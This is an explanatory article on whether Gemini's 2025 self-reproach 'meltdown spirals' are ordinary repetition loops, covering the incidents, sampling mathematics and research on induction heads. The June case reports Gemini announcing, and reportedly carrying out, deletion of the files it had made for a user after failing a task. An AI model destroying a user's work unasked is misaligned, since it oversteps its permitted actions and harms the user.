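# Repetition loops as an explanation of language-model meltdowns

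## What is a meltdown spiral, and what does the repetition explanation claim?

A meltdown spiral is a run of language-model output in which self-reproach, panic or despair replaces work on the task. The best-known examples came from Gemini, Google's family of models, between June and August 2025, mostly while it was writing or repairing code. In one, the model wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row.

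Language models also get stuck repeating text that has nothing to do with feelings. Well before the Gemini cases, researchers knew that generated text can collapse into repetition or incoherence, which they call text degeneration. The repetition explanation treats meltdown spirals as examples of this. On this view, the model fell into a loop that happened to contain self-reproach, and the wording is unrelated to the cause.

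### The Gemini cases

On June 23, 2025, the engineer Duncan Haldane posted a screenshot on X of Gemini giving up on a coding problem. In the longest excerpt, reproduced in John D. Cook's blog post *Self-loathing AI*, Gemini wrote that the code and the test were cursed and that it was a fool. It advised Haldane to find a more competent assistant and finished with "I will now delete all the files I created." According to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*, it then deleted them, but Gemini only announces the deletion in the quoted text, so it is unclear whether any files were lost.

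The July case is much longer. A Reddit user called Level-Impossible13 had left Gemini to build a compiler in Cursor, a code editor in which a model can change files, run tests and read the results unattended. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* follows the log in order. After a first round of repairs, Gemini wrote that it expected the next test to pass. Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error in a macro. After four more attempts it wrote "this is the moment of truth" and, immediately afterwards, "I am defeated". Its comments grew steadily more despondent over more than 20 further attempts. In a final report it called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet, the universe, and all possible and impossible universes, and the 86 identical sentences came after that list.

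Another user asked Gemini to merge some old API description files into one. BGR's *Gemini Has A Major Confidence Problem* quotes the model giving up, saying it was not a good assistant, and calling itself a dunderhead, a half-wit, a nitwit and a dimwit. The insults kept changing, so this case is a poor match for the idea of a model stuck repeating the same words. A few weeks after the July case, PC Gamer's *Google's self-loathing Gemini chatbot admits to being wrong 'every single time'* described a session in which Gemini apologised for its bad code and offered to pay a freelance developer to fix it, but the published excerpt contains no loop. Futurism quoted a user who found "constant self-loathing" in the model's reasoning whenever it was failing at a task.

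Nearly all of this evidence comes from screenshots that users chose to post, and people post the funniest ones. The press reports don't give the exact model version or the sampling settings for the July session, which control how a model picks its words and are explained below. The AI Incident Database groups the cases as *Incident 1173* and describes "increasingly extreme negative self-descriptions", but its entry relies on the same news coverage. Google accepted the transcripts as genuine, which is the best reason to believe they are.

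### What Google said

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied on X on August 7, 2025: "This is an annoying infinite looping bug we are working to fix!" He added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". According to Business Insider's *Google says it's working on a fix for Gemini's self-loathing* (2025), he was answering a user who had shared both the June and the July posts. The July transcript ends in an obvious loop, but the June message, as published, does not repeat itself, so his reply is weaker evidence that looping explains the June message.

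A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the bug "affects less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic" and that Google had already shipped updates addressing it in the month since the July example appeared. Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* reproduces the statement. The figure is an upper bound with no stated method. "Traffic" could mean requests, conversations or tokens, and the figure could cover every kind of looping or only the self-reproachful kind. For a service of Gemini's size, anything close to 1 percent would be a lot of broken sessions.

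Google gave no technical explanation. The spokesperson did not say what the updates changed, TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* noted the lack of further detail, and Google did not answer Business Insider's questions. A reporter for Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) asked Gemini about it, and Gemini replied that it had no feelings and had suffered an infinite looping bug. This reply does not independently confirm a bug, because Gemini referred to the news coverage in the same exchange.

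Kilpatrick's one-line statement is the closest thing to an official version of the repetition explanation. Cook described the mechanism just as informally, writing that since these models work by predicting the next token, it is easy to imagine that one that starts digging a hole will not stop.

In a later account, the repetition came first and the self-reproach was about it, whereas in the July log the self-reproach came first. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes "doom spirals" in Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Village, a public experiment where several AI agents run for weeks on shared goals while anyone can watch. Kozobarich and Horwitz are regular spectators with no tie to the project. In one episode they describe, the model kept sending the same chat message, failed to stop, and then wrote at length about a compulsion that turned its attempts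 at self-correction into the failure itself. They call their piece far from rigorous and do not date the episode, so it may have happened before or after Google's fix.

### How a model produces text

Whether a loop can explain any of this depends on how the text comes into being. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it reads everything in its context, which includes the user's request, any test results and all of its own earlier output, and assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is

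p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the choice concentrates on the likeliest tokens. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again. This is autoregressive decoding. It stops when the model produces a special end token or when the surrounding software cuts it off.

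Suppose the text so far ends in "I am a" and only three continuations are possible, with invented scores of 3, 2 and 1:

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disgrace | 3 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| failure | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| fool | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The scores are the same in every column. Halving the temperature makes the most likely token much more probable, and doubling it raises the combined probability of the others. As T approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 100 percent, so a temperature setting of zero means greedy decoding, which always picks that token.

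Two further settings shorten the list of tokens before one is drawn. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p, then rescales those probabilities to add up to one. With T = 1 and p = 0.9 in the example, "disgrace" and "failure" together reach 91 percent, so top-p drops "fool" and rescales the other two to about 73 and 27 percent. When a single token reaches the threshold, top-p removes every alternative and that token is certain to be chosen. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists defaults of temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64 for the model, which was released in July 2026. With those defaults, any token with a probability of 95 percent or more is always chosen.

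The procedure does not distinguish text the model wrote from text a person wrote. Once "I am a disgrace" is in the context, the model uses it to predict what comes next, just as it uses the user's instructions.

### Loops in later Gemini models

Many recent models also write a private draft before the visible answer. Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026) explains that the thinking level controls how long the model may work on this draft, while temperature controls how random the next word is. The model generates the draft token by token, as it does the answer, so the draft can loop too.

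Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, from November 2025, strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 for these models and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on hard mathematical and reasoning tasks. Neither Kilpatrick nor the spokesperson had connected the 2025 incidents with a sampling setting. The advice fits the table above, since a low temperature makes the most likely next token even more likely. It does not explain the July transcript, because the temperature in that session is unknown.

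The loops that users reported from Gemini 3 models often contained no emotional language. In February 2026, a developer asked Gemini 3.1 Pro a routine question about starting a web server. According to Carlos01, in *[Bug] Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*, the model leaked its private reasoning into the answer, then printed "Done", "Yes", "End thought" and similar phrases for hundreds of lines. Another forum post, *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs*, described drafts that checked the same formatting rules over and over. Its estimate that about 30 percent of requests failed comes from one customer using long, complicated prompts, so it is weak evidence about Gemini in general. Both posts show that a Gemini model can loop without self-reproach, as the repetition explanation requires.

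Google has since removed developers' control over sampling in Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores custom values for temperature, top-p and top-k. A blog post by the developer Vincent Schmalbach, *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature...*, reports that Google's migration guide warns that future generations will reject requests containing these values. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, in a copy from October 2026, promises agent workflows with substantially fewer "failed loops and errors", but gives no figure and does not mention self-reproach. There is a hint of improvement in self-reproach in Gemma, Google's family of openly downloadable models. In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah tried several ways to provoke frustration in Gemma 4, whose predecessor had become known for it, but they did not succeed and could not say why.

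### Four claims in one

People who call a meltdown "just a loop" are usually making several claims at once. Separating them helps, because evidence for one often doesn't support another.

1. Self-reinforcement keeps the spiral going: each time a passage recurs in the context, its probability rises, so the next repeat is more likely than the last.
2. Ordinary degeneration also starts the spiral, by the same route that leads to a wall of "Done".
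3. The emotional content is incidental, and a loop of neutral words would have begun, run and ended in the same way.
4. A repetition penalty alone would stop it. Such a penalty lowers the score of tokens or continuations that have already occurred, before the software draws the next one.

Kilpatrick's phrase implies something like the self-reinforcement claim, and his joke about Gemini's day suggests that he also thought the emotion was incidental. He didn't say how the spirals begin or whether a penalty would fix them.

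The 86 identical sentences at the end of the July log are what self-reinforcement would produce. By then Gemini had failed at the same bug more than two dozen times and had been disparaging itself through much of the session, in sentences that differed from one another. Self-reinforcement could therefore explain all the identical sentences without explaining how a debugging session turned into self-abuse. A looser form of the idea might also explain the earlier self-disparagement. One reader of the LessWrong post *Gemma Needs Help* suggested that Google's models are unusually swayed by their own earlier replies, so that a context full of humility and self-loathing leads to more of both in new words. This is one reader's impression, and it stretches "repetition" well beyond the copying of a phrase.

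The claim that the emotion is incidental could be false even if degeneration both starts and sustains the loop. Models might fall into self-reproachful text more easily than neutral text, or the self-reproach might change what an agent does next. Writing "Done" four hundred times wastes money, but an agent that announces it can no longer be trusted may go on to delete a project. Haldane reported much better results after he began encouraging the model, which suggests that tone matters, but he ran no comparison. *Gemma Needs Therapy*, a more systematic study, found emotional instability in Gemma and Gemini but not in the other model families it tested, so something particular to Google's models seems to be involved, whether or not repetition is part of it.

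One rival explanation is a functional form of distress, meaning an internal state that affects the output somewhat as distress affects behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. Another, proposed by a commenter cited by Engadget, is that the model imitates the frustrated programmers whose posts are in its training data. A third is over-trained apology, where a model that has learned to please above all else can only apologise when it fails at a task. None of these rules out self-reinforcement. A model could start berating itself because programmers do, and then keep repeating a sentence because it has already written it.

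The claim about penalties is the most practical of the four and the least certain. A penalty on repeated wording directly targets the eighty-seventh "I am a disgrace." There is much less repeated wording to penalize in the file-merging session, where the insults changed from "dunderhead" to "half-wit" to "nitwit", and none that is obvious in Haldane's screenshot. Outside developers cannot test the claim on Gemini 3.6 Flash, because Google sets both of that model's repetition penalties (frequency and presence) to zero by default, and a request for any other value returns an error.

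## Why does repeated text become more likely, and when can a loop no longer end?

Of the four claims, self-reinforcement is the easiest to test. Anyone with an open-weight model can paste the same sentence into its context repeatedly and measure the probability the model assigns to another copy. Researchers have done this since 2019, mostly with sentences unrelated to failure or shame.

### From GPT-2 to a measured effect

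In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the openings of web pages to GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. With each of several decoding methods, the model wrote 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. The researchers counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced such endings 73.66 percent of the time, compared with 0.28 percent in human text. Top-p sampling, which the paper introduced, produced them 0.36 percent of the time with a threshold of 0.95.

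The model was the same throughout, so the gap comes from how the software picked tokens. Lower temperatures raised the rate again. Only 0.78 percent of outputs ended in repetition under top-k sampling with k = 40, but adding a temperature of 0.7 raised that to 8.86 percent.

Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase became more probable each time it recurred in the context, which they called a positive feedback loop. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, whether long or short, including randomly sampled ones. They conjectured that people don't write this way because people tend to avoid stating the obvious, so human text regularly includes less likely words. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next word.

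Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this observation experimentally in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They pasted a sentence 100 times into the context of a 750-million-parameter model, which they had trained on Wikipedia articles, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, if the sentence is "I love oranges", the model has to predict "oranges" after "I love" in both the first and second copies, but in the second copy the whole sentence already appears earlier in the context. Any difference between the two probabilities comes from that earlier copy.

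The experiment used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the tokens in all three sets. With more copies, the average probability rose almost without a dip until it levelled off. The random strings are the most telling evidence for the repetition explanation, because repetition still made them more likely even though they have no meaning.

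Repetition raised the probability of sentences from Wikipedia and books faster than that of the random strings. When Xu and colleagues divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. In Gemini's July transcript, "I am a disgrace" was presumably a likely sentence after more than 20 rounds of despondent comments, and likely sentences reinforce themselves most strongly. The earlier self-reproach could therefore have helped the loop start without having any further effect on it. This is an inference, though, because Xu and colleagues tested a much smaller model, not Gemini.

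Xu and colleagues pasted in 100 copies because models don't get stuck reliably, and the loops they produce by themselves often contain stray tokens or small changes, which makes copies hard to compare token by token. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) instead measured the effect during ordinary generation, using GPT2-XL. They counted how often a token came back with a higher probability than at its previous occurrence. That happened for 44 percent of tokens under greedy decoding, 24 percent under top-k and 18 percent under top-p. For runs of four tokens, the figures were 38, 5 and 2 percent. Random choices evidently break up the sequences that would otherwise strengthen a loop. At the time, Zhu and colleagues only conjectured that self-reinforcement also occurs in larger models.

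### Where the tendency comes from

A model is unlikely to learn loops by imitation, because people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, consecutive repeats made up about 0.02 percent of sentences. Milder repetition is common, though, such as the repeated use of a general's name in an article about him.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) examined 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia in windows of 1,024 tokens and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a window, the more likely it was to occur again. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the text it sees, so raising the probability of words already in the context is a good strategy. As the subject of a normal article changes, new words take probability from the old ones, but a loop adds no new words, so the same strategy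 keeps raising the probability of the repeated ones.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found evidence for the same idea by varying the training data. They sorted the texts in five datasets by how repetitive they were, split each dataset into portions, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each portion. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold. Because this correlation could have other causes, Li and colleagues also randomly hid repeated words during training from the model's attention mechanism, the part that draws on earlier tokens. Repetition in the output fell substantially.

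Fine-tuning can also reduce repetition. Before fine-tuning, 48 percent of the two-token sequences in greedy output from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were repeats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers with little repetition, cut that to 15 percent. With instruction data built from Wikipedia text, which contained nearly twice as much repetition as Alpaca, the figure was 54 percent. The reduction seems to come from the low repetition in the data rather than the instruction format.

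Increasing a model's size doesn't by itself eliminate repetition. In OPT, another family of Meta models, repetition dropped sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and more slowly after that, and the 66-billion-parameter version still repeated itself a good deal. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* reports that larger models pick up the reinforcement pattern more effectively. These findings are compatible, since a larger model may start fewer loops but raise the probability of each repeated sentence more once a loop has begun.

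### How high the probability climbs

The most detailed measurements come from *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, October 2026), which examines whether a model can still get out of a loop after repeating something *n* times, but not how loops begin. Chen and Wang tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, plus a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They repeated each of 150 English sentences, 150 Chinese sentences and 22 hand-written items, such as lines of dialogue and code, up to 200 times. Because they supplied the text themselves, they could read the probability of every token in every copy without waiting for a model to get stuck.

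Near certainty, percentages are awkward to compare, so Chen and Wang report log-odds. If the token that continues the loop has probability *q*, its log-odds are

ln(q / (1 − q))

Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 2.2 means a probability of about 90 percent, and 2.9 means about 95 percent. In all eleven models, the log-odds of a typical token rose steeply over the first few copies, and in most they then kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, they ranged from 6 for Llama 3.2 3B to 18 for Gemma 2 9B. Log-odds of 6 mean a probability of 99.75 percent, while log-odds of 18 leave all the alternatives together a chance of about one in 66 million.

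This settles the conjecture by Zhu and colleagues for models up to about five times the size of theirs. It is less clear how well the numbers apply to Gemini, because Chen and Wang placed their copies at the beginning of an otherwise empty context, whereas Gemini's repeated sentence came at the end of a long debugging session, with test results and user instructions still in the context. That earlier text could help end the loop or, if it was mostly self-reproach, strengthen it.

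### The chance that a loop survives

The probability that a verbatim loop lasts for a given number of tokens is the product of the probabilities that it continues at each step. Each of these is a single number because, as long as the loop continues, every token so far is known and there is only one possible context. Working out how likely a model is to produce other features in its next few hundred tokens normally means averaging over an enormous number of possible texts.

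Suppose the repeated sentence has *L* tokens and the context already holds *n* copies. Write q(n, 1) for the probability that the sampler picks the first token of the next copy, q(n, 2) for the second, and so on. The probability of one more complete copy is

Q(n) = q(n, 1) × q(n, 2) × … × q(n, L)

and, starting from *k* copies, the probability of at least *m* more is

Q(k) × Q(k+1) × … × Q(k+m−1)

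This survival product holds for any sampler, provided that each *q* is the probability after temperature, top-p and any other settings are applied. When Chen and Wang compared it with random sampling, the formula gave a survival rate of 0.786 and the sampled loops had a rate of 0.789.

Gemini's run in July shows how demanding a long loop is. For an even chance of 86 further copies, assuming that every copy is equally likely to survive, Q must satisfy Q^86 = 0.5. That gives Q = 0.992. If "I am a disgrace." takes five tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop, each token needs a probability of about 0.998. Small changes in that figure make an enormous difference:

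| Probability of each token | Probability of one more copy | Chance of 86 more copies |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.4% | about 1 in 4 billion |
| 99% | 95.1% | 1.3% |
| 99.84% | 99.2% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 65% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 96% |

In real loops, the probability varies from token to token, and the least likely token lowers the product most. If four of the five tokens were certain, the remaining one would need a probability of only 99.2 percent to give the same product. The least likely token is probably the first one in each new copy, where the model could instead begin a different sentence or end its reply.

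Without truncation, the models Chen and Wang tested differed widely in how likely they were to leave a loop after 200 copies of the repeated text. The median chance of escape per copy was about 10 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and about one in 6,300 for Qwen3 8B. If those rates stayed fixed, the chance of producing another 86 copies would be roughly 0.01 percent for the Llama model and nearly 99 percent for the Qwen model.

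A loop can run forever even if it has some chance of ending at every step, provided that chance shrinks fast enough. Suppose the chance of leaving is 1/4 at the first copy, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The product of the survival probabilities falls towards one half but never below it, so half of such loops would never end. If the chance of leaving never drops below some fixed value above zero, the loop is certain to end. With a minimum of 10 percent per copy, it lasts at most nine more copies on average. With a minimum of one in 6,300, the average could be thousands of copies, by which time most software would have stopped the output.

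One limitation is that the formula measures the time until the first deviation. If a model writes "I am such a disgrace" and then returns to the old sentence, it has escaped the loop by this measure, although a reader would say that it was still stuck.

### When the exit closes

Top-p sampling discards unlikely tokens, which removes most of the nonsense, but in a loop it can also remove every token that would end the loop. Chen and Wang say that a position in the loop locks when the sampler leaves the loop's next token as the only candidate. The whole loop locks when this happens at every position in the repeated sentence, from some copy of the sentence onward.

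The condition under which a loop can no longer end depends on the sampler. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's.

| Sampler | Tokens it keeps | When a position locks |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | All of them | Never |
| Top-p, with p above 0.5 | The smallest set of likeliest tokens that together reach p | The loop token has a probability of at least p |
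| Min-p, with fraction β | Every token with at least β times the top probability | The runner-up has less than β times the loop token's probability |
| Greedy decoding | The likeliest token | The loop token is the likeliest |

The first row follows from the softmax formula, which gives every token with a finite score a probability above zero. With top-p at 0.9, a loop token at 92 percent locks the loop because no other token can be sampled, while at 88 percent at least one other token still can be. The threshold needs to be above 0.5 because otherwise a token could reach it without being the most likely.

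Under min-p, whether a position locks depends on the probabilities of the loop token and its most likely alternative, not on the total probability of the alternatives. With β = 0.1 and a loop token at 80 percent, the cutoff is 8 percent. If the most likely alternative has 7 percent, min-p removes everything except the loop token and the position locks, although top-p 0.9 would have kept at least one alternative. If the loop token has 89 percent and a single alternative has 11 percent, both samplers keep the alternative and the position stays open. Greedy decoding locks most easily because it always picks the most likely token, so a loop token at 40 percent locks if every alternative has less.

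Chen and Wang checked the top-p and min-p conditions on four models, at about 160,000 positions in each, and found no exceptions. Applying top-k before top-p can only make a lock easier, because top-k removes the least likely tokens and rescales the rest, which increases the loop token's share of the probability.

Under untruncated sampling, a loop whose tokens each have a probability of 95 percent has about a one-in-four-billion chance of producing 86 more copies, or 430 tokens, as the table above shows. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, the default for Gemini 3.6 Flash, makes each of those tokens certain, so the loop continues until something outside the model stops it.

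A loop still has to last long enough to reach this state. In all eleven models, a typical token's probability was already above the top-p thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 after a single copy, but the loop can still end if even one token is below the threshold. Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 copies before half of the sentences had every token at 90 percent or more. Near the end of the test, between 71 and 100 percent of the repeated items had no way to end through their last ten copies under top-p 0.9, compared with none under untruncated sampling.

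Many loops would have ended before then. Starting from three copies, the average chance of following the loop to the end of the measured sequence under top-p 0.9 was 70 percent for Qwen3 8B, 11 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.1 percent for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's chance was the lowest of the three even though it had the highest log-odds after 200 copies, because the log-odds describe a typical token late in the loop, while staying in the loop from the third copy depends on the least likely tokens early on. Model size did not reliably predict the chance of staying in the loop. Among the Qwen3 models, the chance rose from 27 percent at 1.7 billion parameters to 70 percent at 8 billion, but in the Llama and Gemma families the larger model was slightly less likely to stay in the loop.

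The July run of 86 sentences was longer than the 71 copies by which half of the test sentences had reached the 90 percent mark in the slowest model. The loop could therefore plausibly have locked, but it need not have, and knowing how the run ended would help to decide. The loop had not locked by that point if Gemini moved on to other text or produced its end token, but it may have if a limit on output length cut the run off. A sampler that adds a repetition penalty can make it possible to leave a locked loop if the penalty grows large enough.

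### How temperature changes the threshold

A lower temperature favours the most likely token, so it should make locks more likely if the software applies it before top-p truncation. The transformers library, which many researchers use, applies the temperature first. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, truncates first by default. In that order the temperature has no effect on locks, because top-p has already chosen the candidates, and if only one remains, rescaling leaves it at 100 percent.

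In that order, a temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales. Suppose the loop token has probability *q* and a single rival holds all the rest. The odds in favour of the loop token go from q / (1 − q) to the same number raised to the power 1/T. To lock under top-p 0.9, the new odds must be at least 9 to 1. With T = 0.7, the original odds therefore need to be only

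9^0.7 ≈ 4.66 to 1

which is a probability of 4.66 / 5.66, or about 0.823. At temperature 1 the loop token needed 0.9. Any position where it has at least 0.823 now locks.

A position can also lock below this threshold, because the threshold covers the hardest case for a lock, a single strong rival. For example, a loop token might have a probability of 80 percent, just below the threshold. If one rival has the other 20 percent, a temperature of 0.7 raises the loop token to about 88 percent and the position stays open. If 20 rivals share the 20 percent equally, the same temperature shrinks each of them so much that the loop token rises to about 96 percent and the position locks.

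When Chen and Wang applied a temperature of 0.7 before top-p 0.9, the final lock set in earlier on all eleven models. The models' median onsets fell from 5–110 copies to 3–38. Google's warning about looping in Gemini 3 models at temperatures below 1.0 is consistent with this result. However, the warning doesn't show that locks cause the looping, since lower temperatures lengthen loops even without a lock.

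### Loops that never lock

Chen and Wang also let models write freely, up to 3,000 new tokens. In the part relevant here, they used 24 prompts asking for structured output such as JSON records, tables, logs and lists. They ran each prompt 15 times, giving 360 generations per setting. They counted a loop when a sequence of at least four tokens occurred five or more times in a row and the repeats covered at least 60 tokens, a definition that Gemini's repeated "I am a disgrace" would easily meet.

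With a temperature of 0.6 and no truncation, no position can lock, but 53 of the 360 generations from Qwen3 4B and 40 of the 360 from Llama 3.1 8B still looped all the way to the limit. With each developer's recommended settings, which combine the same temperature with truncation, the counts were 59 for Qwen and 54 for Llama. Truncation made some difference for Llama and little for Qwen. In most of these runs, the loop could have ended but didn't within the space available. To a user watching the screen, a loop with a chance of one in several thousand of ending at each copy looks the same as a loop that can't end.

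Raising the temperature reduced looping more than removing the truncation did. At temperature 1.0, still with no truncation, 24 of the Qwen generations and none of the Llama generations looped to the limit. However, Llama delivered only 47 percent of the items the prompts had asked for at these settings, compared with 66 percent under its recommended settings. Qwen's share rose from 34 to 40 percent.

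Structured output is especially prone to loops because one record in a table resembles the next. With the recommended settings, 21 percent of Qwen's structured generations and 16 percent of Llama's contained a loop of some length, compared with 0 and 7 percent when the same models wrote ordinary prose. Gemini's self-reproach was prose, but it came after dozens of rounds of failed tests and similar comments, which made the context repetitive too.

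## Which parts of the network do the copying?

The measurements so far compared a model's input text with its output probabilities. Other researchers have looked inside open models for the parts that make repeated text more likely. This work is a harder test of the repetition explanation, because two loops that look the same can have different causes. If "I am a disgrace" and a long run of "Done" depended on the same parts of the network, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared cause than their resemblance is.

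Gemini, Llama and the other models discussed so far are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a vector, and every layer updates it in two steps. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network of thousands of units called neurons then transforms the vector without using any other token's vector. After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's vector into a score for each possible next token. Llama 3.1 8B, a typical model of its size, has 32 layers, 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons.

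### How an induction head copies

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If the context reads "I am a disgrace. I am a", the head finds the earlier "a" and copies "disgrace" as a prediction for the next token.

1. In an earlier layer, a different head has added to each token's vector some information about the token before it. The vector for "disgrace" therefore includes the fact that "a" came just before.
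2. At the final "a", the induction head compares the current token with that information. "Disgrace" is a match, so the head gives it a large share of its attention.
3. The head copies the identity of the matched token into the current vector, which raises the score of "disgrace" as the next token.

If the sampler picks "disgrace", the same steps then favour the full stop, then "I", and so on through the sentence. These steps don't depend on meaning, which fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that even random strings reinforce themselves. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) used random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated four times, to locate induction heads. They picked the heads that paid most attention to the token due to come next.

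The size of the boost can determine whether a position locks. In the earlier temperature table, "disgrace" had a probability of 66.5 percent at temperature 1. Adding 2 to its score raises that to 93.6 percent, and adding 3 raises it to 97.6 percent, which is high enough to lock the position under top-p 0.95.

Induction heads could also explain why the probability keeps climbing as copies accumulate. A head's attention adds up to 100 percent. If one match gets as much attention as the rest of the context combined, it gets 50 percent. Two equally weighted matches together get 67 percent, and nine get 90 percent, provided the rest of the context keeps the same weight. Not all real heads weight matches equally. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in the context of a small Qwen model. One induction head spread its attention about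 equally over the copies, while another gave more to the most recent one and so would gain less from extra copies.

The concept goes back to Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022). According to Doan and colleagues, the 2022 paper showed that these heads appear abruptly early in training and that removing them destroys most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If so, loops would be a side effect of heads that are otherwise useful. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ask whether all in-context learning depends on these heads. Researchers often cite timing as evidence that it does, because the heads emerge just as the model's prediction error drops sharply, but this doesn't show that one causes the other.

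### The "toxicity" proposal

In May 2025, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, proposed that loops happen when induction heads drown out all the others. They split the next-token scores into the part that comes from induction heads and the part that comes from other heads, and defined a toxicity ratio, roughly

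τ = size of induction part / (size of induction part + size of other part)

They called the model toxic when τ reached 0.65, where the induction part is almost twice as large as the rest.

When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B to repeat a word 512 times, the ratio rose sharply, but it stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmark questions. They also tracked entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell more than five times as fast in the toxic condition.

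This is weak evidence about unwanted loops, because the model had been told to repeat itself and induction heads should be active when a model copies on request. The mathematical argument is no stronger, since it starts from a model that assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, unlike a trained model in the middle of a reply.

Wang and colleagues reported an intervention that could have strengthened the case. They divided the output of the induction heads by a logarithm that grows with the length of the reply, and said the model could then follow repetition counts accurately up to 512. But a table in the same paper gives a result of 118.9 for this method on the 512-repetition test, which seems to contradict the claim. They withdrew the paper in December 2025 with the comment "Need to be refined". The March 2026 survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*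 still presents the theory as an explanation of repetition.

In a LessWrong post, *Ablating induction heads leads to an increase in local...*, however, removing induction heads from GPT-2 small made its text more repetitive over short distances, and GPT-2 medium behaved similarly. Overall entropy also rose, whereas the toxicity theory links repetition to falling entropy. This is a forum post about an old, small model family, but the result is a reason to doubt that induction heads are the only source of loops.

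### Two routes into the same loop

In *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), Mahaut and Franzon compared loops that a model fell into by itself with loops that it copied from the prompt. In the April 2025 version, they gave the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences to Pythia 1.4B, an open research model, and let it continue with greedy decoding. It began repeating itself in 82 percent of cases. For each of these natural loops, they built a second prompt that contained only the repeated passage, written twice. Both prompts produced exactly the same output, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop arose.

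The model's confidence was high from the first round in the natural loops, but in the copied loops it started low and jumped once the context contained two copies. Part of this difference may arise because Mahaut and Franzon kept only natural prompts that had already led to a loop.

The attention heads are more informative. For each head, Mahaut and Franzon estimated how strongly it favoured the loop's next token over the most likely alternative. Two heads supported the loop in both conditions, but in the natural loops they reached full strength about two rounds late, when the context first contained two identical passages. A third head supported only the natural loops, and a fourth only the copied ones. Support came from many heads in the natural loops but from a few in the copied loops, where some heads also opposed the repetition.

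Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something other than the copying heads starts a natural loop, and that the first few repetitions then activate those heads. If Gemini works similarly, the long run of failed tests and despondent comments could have produced the first one or two repetitions of "I am a disgrace", and the copying heads could have produced the rest. However, the comparison used only Pythia models, and in the smallest, which has 70 million parameters, the two kinds of loop relied on much the same heads.

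### Repetition neurons and features

Individual neurons are involved as well as attention heads. In *Repetition Neurons* (2024), Hiraoka and Inui collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and compared every neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the next 30. A small number of neurons became much more active, and in Gemma 2B the activation of the strongest ones kept rising as the loop went on. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a second cluster around the middle of the network.

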